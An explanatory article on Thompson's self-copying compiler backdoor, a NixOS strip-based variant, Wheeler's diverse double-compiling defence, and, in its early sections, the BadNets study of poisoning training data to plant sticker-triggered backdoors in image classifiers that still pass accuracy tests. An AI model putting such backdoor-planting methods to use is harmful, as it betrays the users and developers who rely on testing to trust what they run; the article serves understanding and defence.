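# The Trusting-Trust Compiler Backdoor and Its Counterpart in Neural Network Weights

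## Background: compilers, binaries and trained models

A trusting-trust attack is a backdoor in a tool that builds software, usually a compiler. The backdoor inserts itself into later copies of the tool, even when people build those copies from clean source code. Ken Thompson made the attack famous in 1984, and David A. Wheeler later worked out a defence, diverse double-compiling, which checks a compiler with a second compiler. The attack and the defence both concern how people can know that the software they run matches the code they reviewed. Developers of neural networks now face a similar problem, because they can review the data and code used to make a model, but what they run is a very large file of numbers that no person wrote.

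Anyone can inspect an open-source program's source code for malicious code, but most users receive a compiled file and have no way to confirm that it matches the source. The Reproducible Builds project, which works on closing this gap, describes how attackers have exploited it. The project cites XcodeGhost, malware that appeared in 2015 and targeted iPhone app developers through their build tools. The developers unknowingly shipped malicious code in their apps.

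### Source code, compiler and binary

Source code is the program text that people read and write. A compiler translates it into a binary, a file of instructions that the processor can carry out directly. A very small program shows the difference:

```
source:  int answer(void) { return 2 + 3; }
binary:  b8 05 00 00 00 c3
```

The upper line is a function in the programming language C. The lower line shows six bytes, in hexadecimal notation, that a compiler for an ordinary PC processor can produce from it. The byte `b8` is the instruction to load a number, the next four bytes are the number 5, and `c3` returns control to the part of the program that called the function.

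The six bytes don't show that the programmer wrote 2 + 3, because the compiler did the sum in advance. `return 1 + 4` would have given the same binary. The name `answer` is also missing from the instructions. One source text can also give many binaries, because a different compiler, or the same compiler with different settings, may choose other instructions for the same job. Changing `05` to `06` in the binary would change the answer without changing the source code. A specialist could spot that change in six bytes, but it would be harder to find in a real program with millions of bytes.

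A compiler is itself a program with source code and a binary, and an earlier compiler had to produce that binary, very often the previous version of the same compiler. In 1962 Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a Lisp compiler in Lisp and ran it in an existing Lisp interpreter (a program that executes source code directly) until it could compile its own source code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes another case, the C compiler, which was written in C. Self-compiling compilers are practical because their developers need to know only one language, any improvement in the code they generate also improves the compiler itself, and compiling such a large program is a demanding test.

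A compiler written in its own language depends on an earlier compiler to build it. Rust's developers wrote their first compiler in another language, OCaml, but abandoned that version long ago. According to the Rust project's *What Bootstrapping does*, the only way to build a modern Rust compiler now is with a slightly older one. The build script downloads a recent binary of the compiler and uses it to compile the current source code. The resulting compiler works, but the older compiler generated its instructions. The script can therefore use this intermediate compiler to compile the same source code again, and users receive the second result. Go, a language developed at Google, follows the same pattern. The instructions in Go's *src/cmd/dist/README* for installing version 1.28 or later are to build the new compiler with version 1.26.0 and then rebuild it with itself.

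GCC's *Makefile Targets* explains that GCC, the main open-source compiler for C, builds itself three times by default. The compiler already on the machine builds the first version, and each version then builds the next. A further command compares the last two, which should be identical because a compiler's output shouldn't depend on which compiler built it. A mismatch reveals a faulty compiler, but a match is weaker evidence of a sound compiler than it seems, because both binaries descend from the compiler originally on the machine.

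### Weights and training

A neural network also turns inputs into outputs, but programmers do not write the rules by which it does so. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, such models learn from data instead of relying on hand-written instructions. The network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers coming out of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. For a whole layer this is

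a₁ = φ(w₁a₀ + b₁)

where a₀ is the list of incoming numbers, w₁ the table of weights, b₁ the constants, φ the fixed function and a₁ the list that goes on to the next layer. In everyday use "the weights" means all the numbers that training sets, the constants included. People choose the number of layers and the function φ. The weights determine what the network then does, whether that is reading traffic signs or writing prose.

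Training finds the weights by gradient descent, which makes repeated small corrections to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight w, and its only training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low. If the loss is the square of the error, it is 16, and its slope at this point is −16, so a small increase in w lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves w against the slope by a fraction of the slope's size, here one tenth, so w rises from 1 to 2.6 and the loss falls to 0.64. The next step takes w to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3, where the output is correct. Training a large model follows the same procedure with billions of weights and many examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months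 on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The one-weight model ends up near 3 from any starting point, but a real network's final weights depend on where it starts. Developers start it from random weights, because if all the neurons in a layer began with the same weights, they would all receive the same corrections and remain copies of one another. Different random starts lead to different final weights, even when the finished networks are about equally good at the task. This is partly because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the file of weights without changing the network's behaviour.

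Chance also enters elsewhere, for instance in the order of the training examples. A computer normally generates its "random" numbers by a formula from a starting number, the seed, so someone who knows the seed can reproduce the sequence. The training recipe is everything that goes into the model, so it includes the seeds along with the data and their order, the code, the settings and the starting weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, suggests that techniques for verifying programs might carry over to training, but lists the randomness of training among the difficulties.

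Models can be built from earlier models, much as compilers are built with earlier compilers. In fine-tuning, developers start with an existing model's weights and adjust them by training further on a smaller, more specific set of data, such as a collection of X-ray images. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. They don't need access to the teacher's weights. The two methods can be combined, as when the Chinese company DeepSeek used the written-out reasoning of its model R1 to fine-tune other models. Distillation can also require little data. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions researchers who used as few as 1,000 examples from leading models to fine-tune highly capable ones.

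### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone planted in a program or model, and the trigger is the input that activates it. On all other inputs, the program or model behaves as its users expect.

Thompson's lecture contains a classic software example, a change to the command that checks passwords when people log in to a Unix computer. The altered command accepts the user's real password, as it should, and also one particular password that Thompson knows. In outline:

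```
honest:      if (password is the user's password) allow login
backdoored:  if (password is the user's password, or "qmxvbtzhwkra") allow login
```

With that second condition in place, Thompson could have logged in as any user by entering the secret password, which is the trigger. Testing is very unlikely to reveal it, because there are about 95 quadrillion strings of twelve lower-case letters, and the login command behaves normally when a tester tries correct passwords and random wrong ones. Anyone reading the source code would easily spot the extra condition, unless an attacker had planted it only in the binary.

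The historical example for neural networks is the traffic-sign classifier in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The paper considers a user who cannot afford to train a network and pays someone else to do it. The user specifies the layers and supplies the training data, the trainer sends back weights, and the user accepts them if the network is accurate enough on test images that the trainer has never seen. A malicious trainer must therefore produce a network that passes this test but gives the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present. Because the user has fixed the layers, the trainer cannot add a separate trigger detector and has to fit the whole backdoor into the weights.

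Gu and colleagues did this by poisoning the training data. They started with 8,612 images of US traffic signs, added copies of some of them with a small sticker placed on the sign, and labelled the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then trained one network in the usual way for each of three stickers, and compared these with a network trained on clean images.

| Network | Accuracy on clean signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
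|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 90.0% | not measured |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb picture | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower picture | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A user who checked only average accuracy would have had little reason to reject any of the three networks. The bomb network was the least well hidden, with an accuracy of 76.3% on clean speed-limit signs, against 88.3% for the network without a backdoor. A user who tested each kind of sign separately might have questioned the low accuracy. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, where the trigger could be a single bright pixel in a corner, errors on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

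Gu and colleagues found traces of the backdoor inside a traffic-sign network. Three groups of neurons in one of its later layers became active only when the trigger, a sticker, was in the picture. The researchers found these groups by comparing the network's activity on images with and without the sticker, so their method requires already knowing the trigger.

In their last experiment, a second user downloads the backdoored US network and adapts it to Swedish signs by retraining only the final layers on clean Swedish images. The early layers, which detect shapes and colours, stay unchanged. The adapted network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network adapted from one without a backdoor. With the sticker present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. The backdoor therefore survived, but its effect was much weaker than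 in the original network, where the trigger caused errors on more than nine signs in ten. The attackers could lower accuracy on stickered signs to 45.1% by multiplying the weights that feed the trigger-detecting neurons by 20 before releasing the network, but this also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%.

These were small image classifiers, and the field has advanced considerably since. Vassilev and colleagues, who call BadNets the first backdoor poisoning attack, list later attacks that use sunglasses or earrings as triggers, keep the poisoned images correctly labeled, or are built to survive fine-tuning.

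### Visibility, self-copying and correspondence

It is easy to run together three different things one might want to know about a backdoor.

Whether anyone can see a backdoor depends on what they examine. Thompson's extra password is obvious in source code but hard to see in a binary, and a backdoor triggered by a sticker hardly shows when the model is tested on clean images.

Backdoors also differ in whether they copy themselves into successors. The login backdoor does not, so compiling a clean login program with a clean compiler removes the secret password. The traffic-sign backdoor did not copy itself either. It reached the Swedish network because a user carried over the US network's weights, and the US network had no part in making its successor. A backdoor in a compiler can copy itself because the compiler builds the next compiler.

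Correspondence means that an artefact, such as a binary or a file of weights, is what its stated source code or training recipe produces. If the malicious trainer falsely claims to have used only the user's clean images, a faithful rerun of the stated recipe would give different weights. If the trainer instead hands over the true recipe, including the stickered images, the weights correspond to it but still contain the backdoor. The way to find it is to look through the training images and notice the stop signs labelled as speed limits.

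## Thompson's self-copying compiler backdoor

A backdoor that exists only in a binary normally disappears when someone rebuilds the program from clean source code. In *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (1974), Paul Karger and Roger Schell described how an attacker could prevent this. They were US Air Force officers who tested the security of Multics, a large time-sharing operating system, partly by planting backdoors, or "trap doors", in its binaries. Recompiling the system would remove these trap doors, but a trap door in the compiler could put them back.

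Multics's developers had written most of its supervisor, the core of the system, in the language PL/I. An attacker could alter the PL/I compiler to recognise the supervisor's modules and add a trap door to their binaries, while omitting the extra instructions from the listing it printed for programmers. The compiler was also written in PL/I, so the altered version could do the same when compiling its own source code, and the trap door would survive recompilation.

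Karger and Schell did not build this trap door. They thought it would cost perhaps five times as much as the attacks they had carried out, because the attacker would need to know the compiler's design in detail. They added that a foreign agent could easily afford several hundred times the cost of those attacks. Their report also suggested recompiling from source as a defence against ordinary trap doors, though a trap door in the compiler would defeat this defence. Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that the contract for the Pentagon's Multics system required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to deliver the source code so that the Pentagon could recompile it.

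Ken Thompson built such a backdoor for Unix within a year or so. In his lecture he credited the idea to an Air Force document that he could no longer identify. Karger and Schell sent him a new copy of their report, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

### The three stages of the lecture

Thompson starts with a programming puzzle, which is to write a program whose output is its own source code. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, gives a one-line solution in Python:

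```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The program contains a template with a gap, because a complete copy of itself would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. The first statement stores the template, which is the text between the quotation marks, under the name `s`. The second statement prints the template with the gap filled by the template itself. In Python, `s%s` replaces the gap, `%r`, with the text of `s` in quotation marks and shortens `%%` to `%`. The output is therefore `s=`, the quoted template and `;print(s%s)`, which together match the original program character for character.

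A program like this can carry extra material. If a programmer adds a comment to the end of the program and also to the end of the template, the longer program still prints itself:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s) # extra';print(s%s) # extra
```

The extra material could also be working code, and there is no limit to its length. Thompson needed this property for his backdoor.

The second stage of the lecture shows that a compiler's binary can hold information that is missing from its source code. In C, programmers write `\n` inside a piece of text to mean a new line, and the compiler has to replace these two characters with the number of the newline character, which is 10. The relevant line of the compiler, simplified from Cox's example, can take two forms:

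```
first version:   if (c == 'n')  c = 10;
later version:   if (c == 'n')  c = '\n';
```

The later version looks circular because it defines `\n` as `\n`, and a compiler with no rule for `\n` will reject it. The developers therefore compile the first version once, which gives them a binary that replaces `\n` with 10. They can then switch to the later version. When the binary compiles that version, it replaces the `'\n'` in the source with 10, so the new binary also contains the number, and binaries compiled with it will too, even though 10 no longer appears in the source code. Thompson, who used the vertical tab character `\v` as his example, called this the closest thing to a "learning" program he had seen.

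In the third stage Thompson gives the compiler a backdoor to pass on in the same way. He adds two rules to its source code, which in outline are:

```
if the program is login:         add the secret password
if the program is the compiler:  add both of these rules
```

The first rule produces the altered login command described earlier, but anyone reading the compiler's source code would notice it. The second rule allows Thompson to delete both rules from the source. It has to insert itself along with the first rule, which raises the same problem of endless copies as the puzzle, and he solved it with the same technique. He compiled the altered source code once with the normal compiler, installed the result as the official compiler and removed the rules from the source. From then on, whenever the installed compiler compiled the clean source code, it inserted both rules into the new compiler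 binary.

### The code from 1975

The lecture only outlined the code. At a conference in March 2023, Thompson said that he still had it and that nobody had ever asked him for it. Russ Cox, one of the developers of Go, asked for it by email and received a file named `nih.a`, for "not invented here". It contains 99 lines of C and a 20-line script that prepares them for use. Cox dates the code to between June 1974 and June 1975, because it does not work on the version of Unix released in June 1974 and the files are dated 19 June 1975.

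Thompson's backdoor only edits text, though Cox had imagined that it would need complicated pattern matching on the compiler's internal representation of a program. It works in the preprocessor, the part of the compiler that reads the source file line by line before translation begins, and compares each line with a few fixed strings. One string is `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`, the line in the login program that encrypts the password a user has typed. When the backdoor finds this line, it adds a few statements after it that accept the password `codenih` for any existing account. The rest of the compiler then translates the altered text as usual.

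The backdoor recognises the compiler by finding three lines in order. The first identifies the file as `cc.c`, the part of the compiler's source code that contains the preprocessor. The second starts the loop that reads the input, and the backdoor adds a call to its line-checking function there. The third is where the preprocessor finishes writing its output, and there the backdoor adds a call to its copying function. At the end of the file, the compiler appends the full text of the backdoor, so the new compiler contains the functions that it now calls. The backdoor stores that text as a long list of byte values with one gap, on the same principle as the Python program. It does nothing when a programmer asks to see the preprocessor's output, where the added lines would otherwise be visible.

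Cox ran the code on an emulated copy of the Sixth Edition of Unix and compared the sizes of the compilers that came out.

| Compiler used | Source code compiled | Size of the new compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 10,724 bytes |
| Clean | With the backdoor added by hand | 12,918 bytes |
| Backdoored | Clean | 12,918 bytes |

In the last case, clean source code produced a backdoored compiler, 2,194 bytes larger than it should have been. Cox installed it, rebuilt the compiler and the login command from clean source, and logged in as the administrator with the password `codenih`.

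The difference in size would reveal the backdoor to anyone with a clean binary. Someone who has only the backdoored compiler cannot make a clean binary by recompiling, and recompiling gives a falsely reassuring result. Cox's first two backdoored binaries differed in six bytes, because the compiler writes the source file's name into its output and he had used two file names. After he recompiled once more, the compiler's output was identical to the compiler itself. GCC's comparison of two successive builds would therefore not detect such a backdoor, as Wheeler (2009) explains in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.

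### The release to the PWB group

Thompson tried the backdoor on colleagues in the Programmer's Workbench (PWB) group at Bell Labs. At the conference in 2023, he said he had arranged for somebody to "steal" the compiler under controlled conditions. Douglas McIlroy, another Bell Labs veteran, recalled that a vigilant member of PWB noticed an experimental compiler on the research group's machine and took it, probably to find out what was new in it. Cox, who compared the many versions of the story, concludes that the compiler put the backdoor into PWB's login command and that it never spread beyond the group.

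The group became suspicious because the compiler grew whenever it compiled itself. Thompson (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, a message to a mailing list on Unix history, says it grew by one byte per rebuild and calls the extra byte "my bug". He had told Cox that the backdoor added an unneeded zero byte to a string each time. According to Cox, this must have been the string that holds the backdoor's own text. Cox also notes that Unix binaries of the time always had an even number of bytes, so the file must have grown by two bytes at every second rebuild. The surviving code does not have the bug.

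PWB's programmers experimented with the compiler until they broke the self-copying part, which left them with a clean compiler. Thompson isn't sure that they ever realised what had happened. In *Thompson trojan put into practice*, a reply on the same list, Linderman (2021) recalled another clue. He believed that Larry Wehr had listed the function names in the compiler's binary and found a reference to a function that appeared nowhere in the source code. These recollections date from more than 45 years after the event and leave open whether anyone at PWB recognised an attack. Wheeler's dissertation stated that nobody ever detected the attack. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, his later web page, corrects this to say that the group noticed the growth, but that he has no evidence that they understood its cause.

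Another backdoor might leave neither clue. A more careful programmer would avoid the growth bug, which Wheeler notes is easy to detect by checking that repeated builds give the same bytes. Function names are optional in a finished binary, and many build processes remove them with a program called strip.

### Four roles

Thompson says in the lecture that he could have used any program that handles other programs, such as an assembler or a loader, or even the microcode inside a processor. Wheeler's dissertation limits its definition of the attack to compilers. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, take up Thompson's broader claim. They divide the attack into four roles and fill them with an altered copy of `strip`.

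| Role | Meaning | Thompson's compiler | The altered strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | The tool's normal work on other programs | Compiles source code | Removes unneeded information from binaries |
| Recognition | How the backdoor decides when to act | Known lines of source code | The name of the running program |
| Implantation | How the backdoor gets into the output | Adds code during compilation | Adds code to the finished binary |
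| Successor edge | The step at which one copy of the tool processes the next | The compiler compiles the compiler | strip strips strip |

Thompson's first rule uses only the first three roles, because the login command does not compile the next version of itself. His second rule uses all four.

### An altered strip in NixOS

Malka and colleagues ran their experiment on NixOS, a Linux distribution. NixOS starts from a bootstrap seed of roughly twenty ready-made programs, including a C compiler and strip. These programs build a first set of tools from source code, and those tools build further ones, ending with a standard set that builds all other software in the distribution. Each package build normally ends with a clean-up step in which strip, which neither reads nor produces source code, processes the new binaries.

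The study assumes an attacker who can replace one program in the seed, for instance by breaking into the system that publishes it, but who cannot change any source code or build instructions. The researchers replaced strip with a version that still does its normal job but also adds a small payload to the binaries it processes. The payload runs when an infected program starts, and then the program continues as usual. If the infected program is itself strip, the payload infects the files that strip is about to process. In a real attack the payload could also steal passwords, for example, but the researchers had it print a fixed message so that they could count the infected programs.

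When NixOS builds a new strip from clean source code, the new binary is clean until the old strip processes it in the clean-up step and infects it. The new strip later infects its own successor in the same way. NixOS builds strip more than once between the seed and the standard tools, and the infection passed along the whole chain. The final copy carried the payload even though the finished tools no longer referred to anything in the seed.

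Malka and colleagues give three conditions for a tool to carry an attack in this way. The build process must rely on a ready-made copy of the tool before building it from source. An earlier copy must modify the newly built copy. The modified copy must then do the same job in later builds.

The researchers checked these conditions for nearly forty tools that the NixOS build process calls by name. Like strip, patchelf meets all three. It changes where a finished program looks for its libraries. The copying tools install and cp are plausible carriers, but whether they handle the new binaries depends on the package. The researchers ruled out make, sed, tar and gzip because these tools do not normally rewrite finished programs.

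However, the three conditions seem narrower than the four roles. Thompson's backdoor edited source text before the compiler translated it. Tar unpacks source code, so a malicious tar could in principle alter the source code of the next tar while unpacking it. It would then fill all four roles without touching a finished binary. The three conditions suit tools that work on binaries after compilation, so a tool that fails them may still be unsafe.

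To see how far the infection would spread, the researchers built the NixOS graphical installer with the altered seed. All of its 1,199 packages built successfully. Of the 3,791 programs they could start from the command line, 3,790 printed the message. The exception was the web browser Firefox, because its build instructions do not run strip. The infected programs were written in several languages, including C, Rust and Go, whereas a backdoor in a C compiler would directly affect only programs compiled with it. NixOS's functional tests for the graphical system all passed. These tests run a full virtual machine and carry out tasks such as installing NixOS from scratch.

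The test results are better evidence of the tests' limits than of how well a real attack would stay hidden. The researchers kept the payload silent during package builds so that it would not disturb any tests, and it printed a harmless message at other times. Even so, the payload was in nearly every program, and neither the builds nor the tests detected it. Anyone who looked for the payload would find it easily, because the researchers labelled it and made it print a message. Diverse double-compiling would not find it, because that method changes the compiler while both builds use the same infected strip.

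### Attacks that a clean rebuild removes

Most known attacks on build tools do not copy themselves into later versions of those tools, even when they affect thousands of programs. XcodeGhost, for example, was malware that reached iPhone apps through their developers' tools. *Improving Trust in Software through Diverse Double-Compiling and Reproducible Builds* (Skrimstad, 2018) describes how the attackers distributed a copy of Apple's development tools with malicious library files, which then became part of the finished apps. One security team counted at least 3,418 infected apps. A developer could clean an app by installing Apple's genuine tools and rebuilding it from the same source code.

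The attack on the software company SolarWinds worked differently, but rebuilding from the unmodified source on a clean machine would also have removed the backdoor. The attackers placed a program on the build machine that waited for the compiler to start and then changed a source file, so the product no longer matched the company's source code. In the compression library xz, attackers hid malicious code among files that accompanied the source code, and the build process for releases activated it. Rebuilding that release could reintroduce the backdoor, so anyone fixing it had to remove the malicious files first.

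Some self-copying malware does not survive a rebuild from clean source with clean tools. When someone runs a program infected with the W32/Induc virus, the virus searches the computer for the development tools of the Delphi programming language and alters a library file that goes into every program compiled there. Each of those programs can then infect other computers. Skrimstad distinguishes this from a trusting-trust attack because the virus sits in the library file and does not normally alter the compiler. Restoring the original file and recompiling produces clean programs. The Shai-Hulud worm steals the login details of JavaScript package maintainers and uses them to publish infected versions of their other packages. Malka and colleagues describe this spread from one package to another as horizontal. The malicious code is in human-readable source files, and rebuilding a package from its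 original source removes it.

In all these cases, the defender can get clean tools from somewhere else or delete a malicious file. After PWB's programmers installed Thompson's binary, their source code was clean but their only official compiler was infected, so they had no malicious file to delete. They would have needed a compiler from before the infection or from elsewhere.

Go's developers wrote version 1.4 in C, and each later version can be built with an earlier one, so anyone can start with a C compiler and work forward to the current version. Cox argues that a backdoor in the Go binaries therefore can't stay hidden. This holds for a backdoor that exists only in those binaries, but each version still processes the next, and anyone rebuilding Go this way must trust the C compiler and the other tools used.

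In 2018, Skrimstad, who built a self-copying backdoor for the Go compiler as a demonstration, knew of no trusting-trust attack outside such experiments. Wheeler has since passed on an anecdote about one, in which a programmer named Mike Stute spent days tracing unwanted messages in a program to a compiler that a former graduate student had altered. Recompiling the compiler from source did not help. The compiler also put a secret password into the login command. Wheeler cites no evidence for the story beyond Stute's own account.

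### Recognising future source code

A compiler backdoor can copy itself only while it recognises the compiler's source code, which maintainers may change at any time. Thompson's version looks for a reading loop that starts with exactly `while(getline()) {`. A programmer who added a space after `while` would unknowingly break the match, and the new compiler would not contain the backdoor.

Changing the third of the lines would instead stop the build with an error about a missing function named `codenih`. The backdoor would already have added the call to this line-checking function, but without the third match it would not append the function's text. A small edit to the source code could therefore expose the backdoor or silently remove it, depending on which line the programmer changed.

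The same weakness explains why the code does not work on the Fifth Edition of Unix. The preprocessor in that version processed only files that began with the character `#`, and `cc.c` did not, so the backdoor could not alter it. Cox also wrote a modern version for the Go compiler, which searches for the definition of the function that reads source files and for a particular statement inside it. This backdoor worked when he rebuilt the compiler from clean source, but renaming the function would defeat it. An attacker can choose lines that rarely change or write a more flexible matching rule, though a more flexible rule adds code that someone could notice. An attacker who keeps access to the project can also adapt the backdoor before a planned change.

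The altered strip avoids this problem because it ignores source code. The payload checks only whether the program it is running in is named strip. If so, it infects every suitable binary that strip is about to process, including any new copy of strip. The developers of strip could rewrite all of it without stopping the infection. The attack still depends on the format of binaries and on a build process that runs strip on each new copy of strip. Malka and colleagues warn that their implementation may not carry over directly to other Linux distributions, some of which may not use strip by default. They followed the infection through several generations of strip, all within a single bootstrap of one version of NixOS. They consider it unclear how long a compiler backdoor would persist in practice, since so few people have built and studied one.

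## Diverse double-compiling: checking a compiler with a second compiler

In 1998 the programmer Henry Spencer suggested, in a very short online posting, that a second compiler could expose a backdoor like Thompson's. Spencer never pursued the idea and eventually forgot it. Wheeler named the technique diverse double-compiling (DDC), published a first paper on it in 2005 and made it the subject of his 2009 dissertation, which contains a formal proof and several demonstrations.

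DDC compiles the suspect compiler's source code twice. Compiling it once with a second compiler and comparing the result with the suspect binary isn't enough. The two would almost certainly differ even if nobody had tampered with anything, because compilers choose different instructions and a compiler is a large program.

### Two compilations and a comparison

Let c(s, x) stand for the binary that compiler x produces from source code s. The suspect binary is cA, and sA is the source code that supposedly belongs to it. An earlier compiler, the parent, supposedly built cA, and sP is the parent's source code. The parent may be an older version of the same compiler. Developers often build the released version of a compiler with itself, in which case sP and sA are the same text. The trusted compiler, cT, comes from somewhere else and must be able to compile sP. The procedure is:

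```
stage 1 = c(sP, cT)         the trusted compiler builds the parent
stage 2 = c(sA, stage 1)    the new parent builds the suspect compiler
compare stage 2 with cA, bit for bit
```

The first step makes a new copy of the parent without using the parent's own binary. In the second step, this copy does the job the original parent supposedly did. If the copy and the original follow the same source code, they should produce the same bytes.

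Suppose, for example, that the developers built a compiler with itself, so that sP and sA are identical. Programs often have to set a register, one of the processor's small storage slots, to zero. On an ordinary PC processor, either the five bytes `b8 00 00 00 00` or the two bytes `31 c0` will do this. A compiler built from sA writes the short form, while the trusted compiler always writes the long one.

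| Binary | Builder | Form in its own code | Form it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Trusted compiler | Long | Short |
| Stage 2 | Stage 1 | Short | Short |
| Clean suspect binary | An earlier copy of itself | Short | Short |

Stage 1 has the long form in its own code because the trusted compiler translated it. But stage 1 behaves as sA specifies, so it writes the short form whenever it compiles a program. Stage 2 therefore contains the short form, as the suspect binary does, and the two match. After only one compilation, the comparison would have been between stage 1 and the suspect binary, which differ wherever the program sets a register to zero.

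Suppose the suspect binary contains Thompson's two rules, but its source code is clean. Rebuilding the compiler with that binary would reproduce the backdoor, but DDC never runs the suspect binary. The trusted compiler doesn't have Thompson's rules and builds stage 1 from clean source, so stage 1 doesn't have them either and cannot put them into stage 2. The comparison fails because the suspect binary contains code that stage 2 lacks. For the 1975 backdoor that Cox revived, stage 2 would be 2,194 bytes smaller than the suspect binary, given a second compiler that could handle the C of that time.

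Wheeler recommends first rebuilding the suspect compiler the way its developers supposedly did and checking whether the result is byte-for-byte identical to the original. A backdoored compiler can pass this check, but the check shows whether the tester has all the right files and settings. Without them, DDC would produce a mismatch unrelated to any backdoor.

### What the proof assumes

Wheeler's dissertation contains three formal proofs, which he produced with an automatic theorem prover. The first shows that if stage 2 and cA are equal, then cA exactly corresponds to sA. By this he means that the binary does nothing more, nothing less and nothing different from what the source code specifies. Apart from definitions, the proof needs two assumptions:

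1. The trusted compiler translates sP accurately.
2. The compiler that sP describes, once accurately translated, translates sA accurately.

Stage 1 therefore translates sA accurately. Stage 2 is the result of that translation, so it corresponds to sA. If cA is byte-for-byte identical to stage 2, then cA also corresponds to sA.

This would be of little use if clean compilers also failed the comparison, so the second proof shows that they pass under normal conditions. This proof requires the parent compiler to be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. A parent that chose at random between equally good instructions could produce different bytes in the original build and in stage 2, even if both copies were clean. Output can also vary with the order in which parallel parts of the compiler finish, or with the memory addresses that the operating system assigns.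 Those addresses affected the output of some versions of the Java compiler javac. Developers can usually remove such variation. GCC, for example, lets users set the seed for its random numbers.

The parent's source code must also avoid depending on any behavior that its language leaves open. Wheeler's example is a C program that reads a number, adds one and prints the result. It must print 6 when given 5, whichever compiler built it, but its output for 2,147,483,648 may depend on the compiler because the C standard guarantees only that an ordinary integer can hold 16 bits. For DDC, the parent has to behave predictably on only one input, the source code sA, and the trusted compiler doesn't have to be deterministic.

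The second proof also assumes that the original parent binary matched its source code and that this parent built cA from sA. The third proof derives the match from the assumption that the parent's own builder translated the parent's source accurately. If the comparison fails, at least one assumption of the second proof is false. Someone may have tampered with the suspect binary, or the tester may have used the wrong compiler settings.

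Wheeler calls a compiler "trusted" if the tester has good reason to believe that it contains no backdoor affecting this one check. The trusted compiler can be slow, produce slow programs and have many bugs, as long as no bug affects the translation of sP. It can even contain a backdoor that attacks other programs. If it contained a different backdoor that did affect sP, stage 2 would most likely differ from the suspect binary and the tester would get a false alarm. The check would wrongly pass only if the trusted compiler made the same malicious change that is already in the suspect binary.

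The tester also has to trust the computer that runs the check, the program that compares the files and the method used to obtain them. An infected operating system could provide a clean copy of the compiler for inspection while running a malicious one. To prevent this, Wheeler proposes shutting the machine down and reading the file directly from its disk.

In practice nobody proves that the trusted compiler is free of the backdoor. Wheeler compares a successful check to a legal proof, which defenders can strengthen by repeating the check with other compilers and computers. To escape detection, an attacker must have tampered with all of them in the same way, usually without knowing which ones the defender will use. The defender can choose them after the attack, or write a simple compiler for the purpose and keep it secret.

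The trusted compiler may be too slow or too limited for daily work. More importantly, people who used it for everything would depend entirely on it, and anyone who altered it could infect everything they built. Using it to check another compiler forces an attacker to corrupt both.

### Demonstrations on four compilers

Wheeler first tried DDC on tcc, a small C compiler, with GCC as the trusted compiler. The files did not match, and it took him much effort to find the two causes, both harmless. One was a bug, already on the project's list of known defects, in how tcc handled negative numbers. It made a tcc built by tcc choose longer instructions in some places than a tcc built by GCC. The other cause was that tcc stored certain numbers in twelve bytes but set only ten of them, so the last two could differ, though they had no effect on any program. For the number zero, a tcc built by GCC wrote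 eleven zero bytes followed by `c9`, while one built by tcc wrote twelve zeros. After Wheeler changed the source code to avoid both problems, DDC reproduced the compiler and its library exactly.

The next test used two small Lisp compilers by Goerigk, one correct and one deliberately corrupted. Both gave the same correct output for a program that calculates factorials, and both reproduced themselves from the correct source code. They differed on a toy login program, which the corrupted compiler replaced with another version. Wheeler ran DDC with an existing Lisp system as the trusted compiler. Stage 2 matched the correct compiler's binary but not the corrupted one's. The differences showed that the corrupted binary contained a copy of the login program's source code and compared its input with stored text, which a legitimate compiler would not need to do.

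GCC was much harder to check because of its size. Wheeler and a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, tried to reproduce the GCC binary shipped with the Linux distribution Fedora. They failed even with help from Red Hat, because Fedora had not recorded everything about how it built the binary. Wheeler therefore built GCC version 3.0.4 himself, using Fedora's newer GCC, and tested the result. The trusted compiler was Intel's icc, which could not easily compile several more recent versions of GCC.

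The first comparison failed here too, for two reasons. GCC's build process writes the name of the working directory into the finished compiler, so both builds had to use the same directory name. The process also reused one library from the previous stage, although GCC's documentation described a complete rebuild at each stage, so the finished compiler contained code from two different compilers. Once Wheeler forced the library to be rebuilt, DDC produced a binary identical to the suspect one, byte for byte.

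The GCC test shows that the method works on a large compiler in everyday use, provided someone is willing to track down every difference. It is weaker evidence that the GCC binaries people install are clean, because Wheeler had made the suspect binary himself and left the assembler, the linker and other supporting programs out of the check. The only malicious compiler in the demonstrations was a small one that he already knew to be malicious.

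As far as Wheeler knows, the first public use of DDC on a binary outside his own work was on the C compiler in GNU Mes, a small program for building other software from source. Its developers compiled it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and always got the same bytes. In *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler welcomes the result but notes that the systems were rather similar. Three of the tests used versions of GCC, and the distributions shared many components, including the Linux kernel. A backdoor old enough to be in all three GCC versions could have affected all three of those tests.

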